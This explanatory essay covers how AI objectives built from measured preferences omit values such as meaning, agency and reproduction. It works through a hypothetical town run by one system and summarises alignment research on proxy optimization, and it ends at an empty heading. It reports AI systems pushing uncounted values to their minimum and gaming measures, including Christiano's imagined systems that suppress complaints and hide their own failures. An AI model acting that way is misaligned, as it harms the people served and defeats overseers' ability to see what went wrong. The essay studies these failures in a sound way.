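# Specifying values that measured preferences omit, such as meaning, agency and reproduction

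## Measured preferences and what they leave out

An AI system that serves people has an objective, a quantity that its designers build or train it to increase. The objective is usually based on measured preferences, which are records of what people want, such as purchases, clicks, ratings and survey answers. No set of records covers everything people care about, and a system that is good at increasing what the records measure can neglect or destroy the rest. The same is true of a ministry or company that manages by targets. Ordinary measurements tend to miss meaning (the sense that one's life and work matter), agency (the ability to shape one's own situation) and reproduction (having children, and the continuation of a community through them).

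A town might put one system in charge of its public services. The system plans the meals delivered to homes and schools, runs the clinics, routes police patrols and allocates housing. Every month the council scores it on the nutritional quality of residents' diets, their health in clinic records, their safety in crime and accident reports, and their satisfaction in a survey. Over five years all four scores rise. During that time, a retired baker stops baking for her street because the delivered bread is free and good. The residents' committee that used to decide how to spend the parks budget stops meeting because the system's plans do better than the committee's on all four measures. The new flats are warm and safe but too small for a child, because building small flats houses a larger number of satisfied tenants for the same money.

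This imaginary town is not obviously a bad place to live, and the baker may be enjoying her mornings. But the council cannot tell from its score, because the four numbers could be the same whether she is relieved or has lost her reason for getting up.

### From measurement to objective

Several decisions turn a fact about people's lives into something a machine works toward. Somebody decides what to record, how to turn the record into a number and how to combine the numbers, and then hands the total to a system that searches for actions that raise it. In the town the total is a weighted sum:

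score = w₁ × nutrition + w₂ × health + w₃ × safety + w₄ × satisfaction

Each weight w fixes how much a point on that measure counts for against a point on the others.

In machine learning, the objective is often a reward function, a formula that scores situations or actions. Developers often estimate it from data instead of writing it by hand. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual assumption behind the estimate, that people pick the option that is more rewarding to them, with some random error. Developers look for the reward function that would make the recorded choices most likely, then train the system to increase the reward. Chatbot developers collect these choices by having people read two answers and mark the better one.

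Developers build a reward function from features, which are measurable properties of a situation. Estimating the weight of each feature from people's choices does not restore what was left out of the record. Even a neural network that picks out its own features can learn only from the recorded choices. If the town estimated its weights from the meals people choose, it would learn a lot about how they value salt but nothing about how they value the baker.

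An observer infers a revealed preference from what someone chooses or does, while a stated preference is what the person reports when asked. The town uses both, logging which meals come back uneaten and running the survey. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also count it as a stated preference when a person marks one chatbot answer as better than another. Choices rank only the options on offer, so residents can't choose the parks committee once it has gone, and stated preferences cover only what people are asked about.

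A proxy is any objective that stands in for the full set of things people value. An omitted value is something people care about that the proxy does not depend on. If the proxy's inputs stay fixed, the score does not change, however much of that value is gained or lost.

### Three faults in a proxy

A proxy can omit a value, give it the wrong weight, or measure it badly. These errors are easy to confuse but need different fixes.

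In the parks committee example, the sum has no term that changes when residents decide something for themselves, and adjusting the four weights cannot add one. A proxy that leaves out at least one valued attribute is a subset proxy. By contrast, if the council has set the weight on nutrition too high relative to satisfaction, the system replaces Friday's chips with lentils, and residents complain. The sum includes both values, but the system exchanges one for the other at a rate the residents would reject. That makes it a trade-off proxy with respect to food, and the council can repair it by changing a weight.

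Safety is an example of bad measurement. Residents care about crime, but the town counts reports of crime. That count falls if there are fewer burglaries or if reporting one becomes more trouble than it is worth. The council needs a better measure, perhaps a regular survey asking residents whether they have been victims. A measure like reported crime can serve well for years, until someone makes it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) discusses how using a metric to improve a system can reach a point where further optimization does nothing or does harm, an effect often called Goodhart's law.

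The town's satisfaction survey may measure agency badly rather than omit it entirely. A resident who misses the committee might give the month a six instead of an eight, so the score carries some trace of agency as long as people notice the loss, mind it and let it affect their answers. But that trace is only a correlation, and the system can weaken it by giving people other reasons to answer eight, such as better meals or a survey that arrives just after lunch. There are also ordinary reasons why people might not notice the loss, mind it or report it.

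### Five reasons why a value goes unmeasured

The simplest reason that measured preferences omit a value is that nobody asked about it. Suppose a landlord surveys his tenants about heating and noise, then makes room for a new boiler by removing the courtyard bench where half the building meets to talk. He would have kept the bench if the survey had asked about it. Designers tend to ask about what is easy to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a service that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity take money and effort, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers include revenue and engagement quality in the objective and leave out the other two. Such omissions are the easiest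 to repair, if someone suspects them.

An open question does not always help, because people leave out what they take for granted. Someone describing the holiday they want will mention the sea and the price, but not that they want to return safely. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, gives the example of a domestic robot whose owner asks for a high-protein dinner when there is no meat in the house. The robot cooks the owner's cat, because the owner never thought to explain that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. Most requests leave out this kind of information, and they work between people because the listener fills in the rest.

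A tacit preference is one that people apply consistently but cannot fully put into words, so a questionnaire will miss it, however long the questionnaire is. For example, a couple might list what they want in a flat, turn down three flats that meet every requirement, and take a fourth that lacks the second bedroom on their list. They cannot say what decided it, but they would probably choose the same way again.

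In other cases a person has no definite preference to report, because they have not formed one yet or hold several that conflict. A woman nearing retirement whose employer asks whether she would like to stay on part-time may have no view, or she may want both the free mornings and the company of her colleagues. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values instead of looking them up, and that preferences can be incomplete, so that someone neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally good. People who have to tick a box on a form will give an answer anyway, and that answer counts in the objective as much as a firm conviction. It may also reflect an adaptive preference, which a person forms by adjusting to what is available.

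Measured preferences also leave out people who cannot be asked, such as newborns, patients in a coma, the dead and people not yet born. Parents who speak two languages have to decide which to use with a newborn, and the child's later opinion will depend partly on what they decided. Others can speak for people who cannot be asked, but then the preference recorded is the spokesperson's.

### Which reasons apply to meaning, agency and reproduction

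Meaning goes unmeasured mostly because people find it hard to put into words and have not settled what they think about it. A question about how meaningful the past month felt would be easy to add to the town's survey, and the baker could answer it. But five years earlier, she would have struggled to say that much of the meaning came from the bread. She may have found that out only when she stopped baking. People's views about meaning also conflict over time. Someone can resent looking after an ailing parent and later count it among the few things that mattered.

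People take agency for granted while they have it, and few services ask users whether they would like to do more of the work themselves. Wishes also conflict here, since the same errand can be both a nuisance and a source of independence. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that a properly designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as parents eventually do with a child. People do not want to become enfeebled in the long run, he argues, so a machine that served their preferences would leave them things to do. On that view, people already prefer to keep their agency, but measurements of their preferences miss it. Russell does not think this will happen automatically, though. He points to E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which everyone is looked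 after and hardly anyone does anything with a purpose. He calls such a future a disaster, as he does nuclear war and the loss of a habitable climate.

Reproduction is hard to capture in measured preferences mainly because some of the people concerned do not exist yet. The town has not asked its residents whether they want children, and many in their twenties would have no settled answer. Nobody can ask the children who might have lived in larger flats. Philosophers dispute whether someone who never exists has lost anything, and a survey cannot settle the question. Residents also assume the town will have a next generation, because it always has had one, so they would not think to list this among the services they expect from the council.

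### How the problem entered AI alignment

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values. Writers in the field often introduce the problem with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved when his food did. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell read the wish as an incomplete statement of what he wanted. In the terms used above, his fault was absence, because he left food out of the wish rather than giving it too little weight. An early web essay, *Value is complex and fragile* (2012), makes the same point with boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, which seems too trivial to specify. A system whose objective included enjoyment but not variety could best meet that objective by finding the most enjoyable experience and repeating it.

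Russell described the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). A system that optimizes over n variables, when its objective depends on only k < n of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. In the town, the time residents spend deciding things adds nothing to the score, so the system loses nothing by replacing the committee's last meeting with one more clinic appointment in the same room. Russell wrote, "You get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." His claim is about what will often happen, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved that the loss has no limit under certain conditions.

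In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell made this part of a criticism of AI research as a whole, which he restates in a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Researchers have worked within what he calls the standard model, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. He argues that outside the laboratory people have very little chance of specifying objectives completely and correctly, and that they cannot necessarily articulate their values in the first place. His main example is social media, where algorithms that optimize for clicks learn to make users more predictable in what they click on. If so, the system alters the preferences it measures, in addition to omitting some values. His evidence is thin. He cites a magazine article he co-wrote, and says only that the effect may be contributing to polarization.

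In his essay *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano focuses on bad measurement. He contrasts easily measured goals, such as raising reported life satisfaction or reducing reported crimes, with the goals people actually have, such as helping people live good lives or preventing crime. Trial and error works well for the easily measured goals. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that succeed, but nobody can find out this way whether voting for Alice would help bring about the society Bob wants. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap between what people can achieve on the two kinds of goals, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for those that produce quick, measurable results. He imagines law enforcement that drives down complaints, eventually by suppressing them and hiding its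 own failures. People would correct such measures for a while, until the corrections became too complicated for human reasoning and themselves came to depend on trial and error. He says that none of these concerns is new.

The failure Christiano has in mind would be hard to notice. In the discussion under the essay, he writes that developers can probably build systems that avoid killing people, for instance by having them do only what is predicted to lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. The videos will still look fine when things have gone wrong. Carl Shulman, replying to him, doubts that such a halfway state would last. He thinks people with fairly well aligned AI would use it to build better aligned AI and to reverse things like the maximization of clicks, while people who had lost the power to reverse them would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. The first outcome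 assumes that people can tell when something needs reversing, but the residents of the town have only four rising numbers to go by.

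## What happens to a value left out of the objective

A town can get better or worse while all four scores rise. The outcome depends on what the system gives up to raise the scores and how far it goes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a small mathematical model of this situation and worked out when leaving a value out does harm.

### Why the omitted value falls to its minimum

In the model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers called attributes, s = (s₁, ..., s_L). Each attribute measures something people care about, such as comfort or agency. A utility function U(s), which nobody needs to be able to write down, gives the total value of a state to the people concerned. U rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.

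People cannot have everything at once, so the model has a cost function C(s). A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and raising any attribute raises the cost. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ. The designers give the system a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The system then changes the world gradually, moving only through possible states, until it maximizes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route it takes, so their results hold for any search method that moves this way.

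Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state.

Suppose the system has settled on a state where meaning, which the proxy leaves out, is still above its lower bound. Reducing meaning a little would not change the proxy, but it would free some resources, because every attribute uses them. Those resources could then raise comfort, which the proxy includes, by a small amount. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy value than the old one, so the system could not have settled on the old one. The same argument works for any omitted attribute.

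The theorem depends on the fact that giving up an uncounted value frees resources that can raise the score. The baker's oven uses electricity and floor space, and baking takes up mornings she could spend at an exercise class that improves her clinic record. As long as some resource can move from an uncounted use to a counted one, the score is not yet at its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the theorem unsurprising and add that the final state may not be bad. If residents cared very little about meaning, they might be better off trading all of it for comfort.

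### A town with four attributes

Suppose the residents care about comfort, health, meaning and agency, each measured by a number that can't fall below zero. Their utility is the sum of the four numbers. The squares of the numbers may add up to at most 100, a constraint that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use in their example of an online recommendation service. Because of the squaring, each additional unit of an attribute uses more of the limit than the last. Raising comfort from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the limit, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15.

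The town starts with comfort and health at 1 each and meaning and agency at 7 each, so its utility is 16. The council scores the system on comfort plus health. If the system raises comfort and health together and lowers meaning and agency by equal amounts, the town passes through the following states.

| Comfort and health, each | Meaning and agency, each | Score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
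| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

At first the residents have good reason to be pleased. They were cold and often ill, and they initially lose only a seventh of a point of meaning for each point of comfort they gain. When all four attributes are at 5, they lose one point of meaning for each point of comfort, and the town is in the best state it can reach. The system continues because the score can still rise. By the time comfort and health are at 7, the residents are losing meaning seven times as fast as they gain comfort. As the score rises by its last 0.14 points, they lose nearly two points of utility and end up worse off than before the system arrived.

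Measuring a different pair of attributes would not have helped. In the recommendation example, which also has four attributes, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every possible pair as the proxy, and utility eventually fell below its starting level each time.

### When the loss has no limit

The harm in the town is limited because meaning and agency cannot fall below zero. An example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) shows the effect of a lower floor. People care about two attributes, x and y, and their utility is x + y. The system maximizes x alone, subject to the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

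If y cannot go below zero, the system ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a utility of about 4.25. If y can go down to −10, the system lowers it to −10 to raise x to about 4.32, and utility falls to about −5.7. With a floor of −100, x is still about 4.32 and utility is about −95.7, so compared with a floor of zero, the system has given up 100 points of y to gain less than a tenth of a point of x.

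Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two general conditions under which optimizing any proxy that leaves something out will eventually reduce utility to or below any given level u, however low.

- For every level of utility, the states that reach at least that level and satisfy the cost constraint form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either unaffordable or worse than the chosen level.
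- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

The theorem also works in reverse. If the compactness condition fails, some incomplete proxy exists that the system can optimize without this guaranteed ruin.

Neth gives a case where it fails. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y, and the system maximizes y. Each extra unit of y adds two to utility and uses up one unit of x, which subtracts one. These rates never change, so people gain from every such trade, even though the proxy ignores x.

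Diminishing returns or rising costs usually rule out such cases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell capture both effects in what they call an attribute's sensitivity, the utility added by a small increase in the attribute divided by the added cost. They prove that the compactness condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows and eventually approaches zero. The proof also requires utility and cost each to be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and each attribute's marginal cost to stay above some fixed positive rate. In the four-attribute town, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.5 for comfort and about 0.07 for meaning, so the council's choice of what to measure was initially a good one.

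### Does the argument need an unlimited loss?

Neth, a philosopher, accepts the first theorem but thinks the second explains poorly why proxies fail, partly because its conclusion depends on how low the floors are. They may be high enough to prevent harm. In the example where y stops at zero, people who start with x and y both at 2 have a utility of 4, and optimizing x raises it to 4.25.

Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a lower limit. With such a function, every state has a utility of at least u when u is low enough, and the set of feasible states extends downward without limit. Yet a lower limit does not make proxies safe. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped function that maps every value to between 0 and 1. The states keep the same ranking and the system makes the same bad trades, but the second theorem no longer applies.

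He proposes two conditions to replace it. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, holds if every best possible state has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. By the first theorem, optimizing the proxy then cannot lead to a best state. The stronger one, Actual Balance, holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and its fall to the floor would make things worse than today, whatever happened to everything else. In that case, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

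Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary, as the four-attribute town shows. With meaning at zero and the other three attributes at 5.77, the town's utility would be 17.3, more than the 16 it began with. Gains in the other attributes could therefore make up for the loss of meaning alone, and the same is true of agency, so Actual Balance does not hold. The town still ends up worse off because the system removes both. If the town had started one row further down the table, with a utility of 18.8, the condition would have held.

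Neth's version is more practical for values like meaning because it needs only a ranking of states, which can be incomplete. Nobody has a unit for measuring how much meaning a town has lost. But Actual Balance is a claim about what people value, and the mathematics cannot establish it. Someone who thinks enough comfort could make up for a total loss of agency will reject the claim for agency.

Neth measures the damage in two ways. In the four-attribute town, the final state is 5.9 points worse than the best possible state and 1.9 points worse than the starting point. The first difference determines how much the council should be willing to pay to find out what residents really value and optimize that, and the second determines whether it should have switched the system on.

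The model covers only subset proxies, which leave out an attribute. Neth points out that a proxy can also include everything in too simple a form, or track something people don't value that usually accompanies something they do value. The first theorem extends to this last kind, because its proof doesn't assume that people value what the proxy measures. If people care only about x and the system maximizes y, x falls to its floor, however strongly the two were correlated beforehand. This is relevant to the town's satisfaction survey, which reflected agency only through a weak correlation.

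All of these results describe the long run, so they don't show how soon the damage starts or how fast it grows. In the model, the world changes only when the system changes it. Neth cites some evidence that gain followed by loss occurs in practice. Gao and colleagues found similar curves in 2023 when they trained systems by reinforcement learning against a simplified reward model, a learned stand-in for a fuller measure of quality.

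### Wrong weights and missing ones

A council that took these results seriously might add meaning to the score, with a rough guess at its weight. The loss from a wrong guess depends on the shape of people's utility functions, and it can be calculated exactly in one simple case.

Suppose the council divides a fixed budget between health, comfort and meaning, giving them shares f₁, f₂ and f₃ that add up to 1. Residents' utility is

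U = w₁ ln f₁ + w₂ ln f₂ + w₃ ln f₃

where the true weights w also add up to 1. The logarithms mean that doubling a share always adds the same amount, so the first pounds spent on anything do the most good. At the best division an extra pound does equal good everywhere, which requires wᵢ/fᵢ to be the same for all three. That happens when the council spends in proportion to the weights, so that fᵢ = wᵢ.

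A council that believes the weights are v will spend in the proportions v. The residents then lose

w₁ ln(w₁/v₁) + w₂ ln(w₂/v₂) + w₃ ln(w₃/v₃)

compared with the best division. This sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and assumed weights, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another.

Suppose the true weights are 0.5 for health, 0.3 for comfort and 0.2 for meaning. If the council assumes 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, every weight is wrong, but the loss is only about 0.02, as bad for residents as a 2% cut in the budget. If it assumes 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, the loss is about 0.43, as bad as a 35% cut. Nearly all of this loss comes from meaning, which gets a twentieth of what it should. Each further tenfold reduction in the weight on meaning adds roughly 0.46 to the loss. With a weight of zero, meaning gets nothing and the loss has no limit.

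In this example the harm is unlimited even though a budget share cannot go below zero, because what matters is how much people lose when the attribute reaches its minimum. Births in a town cannot go below zero either, but fifty years without any would end the town. The unlimited harm depends on the assumed logarithm, though. In the four-attribute town, where utility is a plain sum, leaving two attributes out of the score lowers utility by only 5.9 points.

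A trade-off proxy that includes every attribute can be harmless or very bad, depending on how wrong its exchange rates are. Suppose the council in the four-attribute town weights comfort and health twice as heavily as meaning and agency. The system ends with comfort and health at 6.3 and the other two at 3.2, for a utility of 19, one point below the best possible. If the council instead weights comfort a hundred times as heavily as each of the others, the system takes comfort almost to 10 and leaves the rest at about 0.1. Utility is then 10.3, well below the 14.1 that resulted from ignoring meaning and agency.

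A trade-off proxy rises with every attribute, so it always leads to the Pareto frontier, the states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. But Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that when the set of possible states is bounded, some trade-off proxy leads to even the worst point on the frontier. They give the example of a system that runs a restaurant's kitchen and has learned to care about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on the rate at which it trades one for the other, it may serve as many meals as the budget allows and give up satisfaction completely. The owner could not rule out this outcome by checking that the objective included both.

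### How fragile value is

Cross and colleagues credit the word "fragile" in this debate to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In 2009 he argued that a future optimized for almost all human values could be worth next to nothing if one were missing. His main example, a mind that lacks boredom, fits the first theorem if time is the scarce resource. Trying anything new takes time away from the best experience found so far, so variety falls to its minimum.

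In a companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he argues that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would remove most of the future's expected value. He does not claim that every omission would do as much damage. He also notes that boredom is harder to specify than it looks, since nobody wants to get bored with breathing. A designer who added a reward for variety would have to say what should vary and what should stay the same.

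Yudkowsky's argument depends on a system that can optimize the whole future unopposed. If several systems with different objectives share the world, perhaps none of them will push its objective to the extreme. The argument also applies to differences between people. If a small difference in values is enough to ruin an optimized future, most people should worry nearly as much about a future optimized for their neighbour's values as about one optimized by a machine whose values are slightly wrong. Some would accept this. Others may blame the extreme optimization instead, since neighbours with slightly different values live together well enough without it.

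Cross and colleagues also test the idea without dividing value into attributes. They imagine researchers who release a system only if its values agree with human ones in nearly every state of the world. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it reduces human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and method of search. In their example, a railway junction has two switches and so four settings, one of which makes two trains crash. A system could value the other three settings exactly as people do but rate the crash as the best. It agrees with people on 75% of the states, but a powerful optimizer will choose the crash.

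In a world that varies continuously, no such test is strict enough. For any permitted disagreement, however small and rare, Cross and colleagues can construct a catastrophic proxy that passes, by adding a very thin spike to the human value function at the worst state. A random check would almost never land on the spike, but an optimizer would choose that state.

They have proved that such proxies exist, but have not shown that training is likely to produce one. The spike is artificial, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned when the test is strict. To estimate the danger, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each proxy, which their model does not specify. They still conclude that designers should limit how hard systems optimize, for instance with quantilizers, which choose among the better actions instead of always taking the best one.

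### Means mistaken for ends

All the attributes considered so far are things people want for their own sake. Institutions also measure many things that people want largely for what they make possible, such as nutritious food and medical appointments. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies what happens when an objective misses this distinction. In the paper's opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it and be thinking of her health. An assistant that sees only her choice cannot tell which, but it should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

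Marklund and colleagues use a very small model to show that this error can lead to the worst outcome available, even though rewarding the steps toward a goal might seem only to encourage a system to take them. In the model, a person spends most of her time in an ordinary state, worth 0 per step. Whenever she tries to leave it, she has only a small chance ε of reaching a preparatory state, which is unpleasant and worth −1. One more step takes her to her goal, which is worth a large amount M, and then she returns to the ordinary state.

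With M at 100 and ε at 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average and yields 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the system's reward function is correct except that it gives the preparatory state M/20, which is 5, instead of −1. Under this function, staying in the preparatory state yields 5 per step, while completing the round yields only about 1.03 because the person spends so much time waiting in the ordinary state. The system therefore keeps the person in the preparatory state permanently, at a true value of −1 per step, the lowest the model allows.

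Here the objective includes the goal itself, with exactly the right reward. A resident of the town might be in the same position if she went to physiotherapy, which she hates, so that she could walk in the mountains with her sister once a year. Every Tuesday she chooses the clinic over staying on the sofa. If a system inferred from this that she likes the clinic, the best way to satisfy that inferred preference could be to make sure her treatment never ended.

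Marklund and colleagues also explain how such an error gets into a reward function. A common method of learning from choices assumes that people compare only the immediate rewards of two options, but people also consider what each option leads to. If people compare single steps in this way, and the data link all the states together, the method learns how promising each state is and treats that as its reward. The harm is severe when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and a system can easily stay in states that are promising but unpleasant. Their proof of severe harm covers only the three-state model. They expect the problem to be more general but say that their formal definition of the error is probably too narrow for real settings.

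### Teachers and piece rates

Economists encountered incomplete objectives in employment contracts long before anyone built such systems. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop developing pupils' curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills in favour of the narrow skills on the tests.

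In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer sees only imperfect signals of the results. Pay is a fixed amount plus a bonus for each signal. In the main version, the personal cost of effort depends only on the total, so a bonus for one task draws effort away from the others. The case for rewarding any task therefore gets weaker as the tasks competing with it become harder to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even when one task has a good measure and the worker would respond strongly to a reward for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this may explain much of why real employment contracts contain so few incentives. They note that a freelance writer may earn by the word while a staff reporter on the same paper gets a salary.

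The fixed wage does not carry over easily to machines. A salaried teacher may still encourage curiosity because she cares about her pupils or takes pride in her work. A system whose objective stays constant whatever it does has no comparable reason to choose one action over another.

Two of Holmstrom and Milgrom's other results are more useful to the town. They find that an employer should restrict outside activities most tightly when performance in the job is hard to reward, so that rules partly replace incentives. They also find that easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks should go in separate jobs. Following the second result, the council could put the system in charge of the meals and the police patrols and leave the parks budget with the residents' committee.

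This would protect the committee only if the two jobs used different resources. Holmstrom and Milgrom's workers have their own limited attention to divide, but a system that runs the town's housing and meals could take the committee's room or its members' free evenings without touching the parks budget.

### When leaving a value out does no harm

Most objectives leave out nearly everything people care about, yet most cause no disaster. A bus timetable, for example, takes no account of friendship. The proof of the first theorem suggests possible reasons, since it requires a system that can save something by reducing the omitted value and that keeps reducing it until there is nothing more to save.

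Omitting a value can be harmless because it rises with the measured ones. If a school counts how many pupils have eaten breakfast and ignores how well they concentrate, feeding them improves both, and making them concentrate less would not help to feed anyone. But the two must stay linked whatever the system does, and past records cover only what people have already tried. If a sugary drink counts as breakfast, the system may raise the count by serving it without improving concentration.

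In other cases the omitted value does not compete for anything the system can use. Residents may love the church bells, and silencing them would free nothing that could raise the system's score on nutrition, health, safety or satisfaction. But the system has no reason to protect the bells, so they could still disappear as a side effect of some other change. The bells also become less safe as the system becomes more capable, because a better planner finds more uses for things. For example, the bell tower might turn out to be the best place in town for an antenna that helps direct police patrols.

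Finally, the optimization may be too weak to reach the harmful stage. In the four-attribute town, the score can rise from 2 to 14, out of a possible 14.14, before utility drops below its starting level. A less capable system, or one that the council switched off early, would have left the residents better off. But a wasteful system could destroy all meaning and agency while raising comfort and health only from 1 to 1.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out this kind of waste in one of their proposed remedies. Even without such waste, the council would have to know when to stop. The best time is when the score reaches 10, but the council couldn't tell this from the score, which keeps rising as before.

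## Meaning and the attempts to measure it

If the council added a question about meaning to its survey, it would need to know what the answers measured and whether they would still measure it once a system was working to raise the scores.

Pleasure is how good an experience feels while it lasts. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how their life is going, which researchers usually record as a number from 0 to 10. Meaning is harder to define. Many psychologists use the term for a sense that one's life makes sense, has a purpose and matters. A father who is up at three in the morning with a sick child feels no pleasure, and he may rate his life that year at 4, but he has no doubt that what he is doing matters.

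Some philosophers think that sincerely feeling that your life is meaningful is not enough to make it so. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), Susan Wolf argues that a meaningful life requires loving things that are worth loving and engaging with them. She discusses Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill forever, and imagines that they also gave him a drug that made him love it. She thinks the drug would make him happier but would not make his life meaningful. He would still rate his life ten out of ten for meaning if a council surveyed him.

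### The experience machine

The best-known argument that people want more than good experiences comes from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the political philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. A customer would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she would come out briefly to choose her next two years of experiences. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need her to stay outside.

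Nozick expected people to refuse a machine that offered better experiences than their lives do. They would have no reason to refuse if experience were all that mattered to them, but Nozick gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not only to feel as if they are doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality that people did not make.

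People might also refuse for reasons unrelated to what they value. They may worry that the machine will break, or prefer their present life because it is the one they have (status quo bias). Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine, connected by mistake, and could either stay or return to reality. 46% chose to stay when told nothing about their real life, 87% when told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and half when told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

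Dan Weijers tried to remove the status quo altogether in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014). Given a scenario close to Nozick's, 84% of his participants refused the machine. He asked others to advise a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life inside a machine and half outside it, with nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences inside. The stranger had to choose one permanently. Of this second group, 55% thought the machine would be better for him.

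These results undermine the use of Nozick's example as proof that nearly everyone values reality above experience. Much of the refusal seems to come from attachment to the life people think they already have. But 45% of Weijers's participants still recommended reality to a man who had enjoyed it much less, which is difficult to explain if they cared only about his experiences. In De Brigard's study, about half were willing to leave a familiar life for one they knew nothing about. The results still support the weaker claim that many people give some weight to things beyond experience, though not always enough to decide the matter. The experiments cannot show whether those people are right. A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and pain ultimately matter, can say they are mistaken about what is good for them.

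Even the weaker claim creates a problem for the town. A system could raise scores on the satisfaction survey by making residents feel useful when they are of no use, which would go against what many of them want.

### Meaning in rich and poor countries

The council needs separate questions about meaning and life satisfaction because the two don't always rise together. In *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations* (2014), Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener used a Gallup poll of about 140,000 people in 132 countries. They found that people in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say that their life had an important purpose or meaning.

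Oishi and Diener traced part of the difference to religion, which was more important to people in the poorer countries. The link remained when they allowed for education, birth rates and individualism. They also found lower suicide rates in countries where more people reported meaning. This suggests that the answers were not merely polite, although some countries record suicides more carefully than others.

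The Global Flourishing Study asks more detailed questions, and its first results, which Tyler VanderWeele, Byron Johnson and colleagues published in 2025, suggest a similar pattern. The study covers about 200,000 people in 22 countries and territories, and the researchers plan to survey them again each year. Participants rate how well they understand their purpose in life and how worthwhile they find the things they do. They also answer questions on happiness, health, character, relationships and money. Several middle-income countries scored higher than richer ones on meaning and relationships, while the richer countries tended to score higher on financial security. On the combined scale from 0 to 10, Indonesia averaged more than 8 and Japan a little under 6.

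The Gallup results are not enough to conclude that Indonesians have better lives than the Japanese. People in some countries avoid the top of any scale, and the word for "purpose" may have a religious sense in one language and sound like a career plan in another. The Gallup question allowed only yes or no, and most people nearly everywhere said yes, so the ranking of countries depended on the small minority who did not. Comparing countries at one time also does not show that getting richer reduces meaning. Following the same people for years will help answer that question, but it will not solve the translation problem.

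The divergence is still a reason not to use one measure as a proxy for the other, but researchers sometimes combine them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares 417 occupations by their estimated exposure to automation. In the 2013 estimates, the most exposed jobs tended to be those that workers found less satisfying and meaningful. In the 2023 estimates, which took account of language models, that relationship weakened or reversed, with teachers and therapists among those now exposed. But the paper averages workers' ratings of satisfaction and meaning into one number, so a job that people find draining but important could score the same as one they find pleasant but pointless.

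### Finding the weights by hypothetical choice

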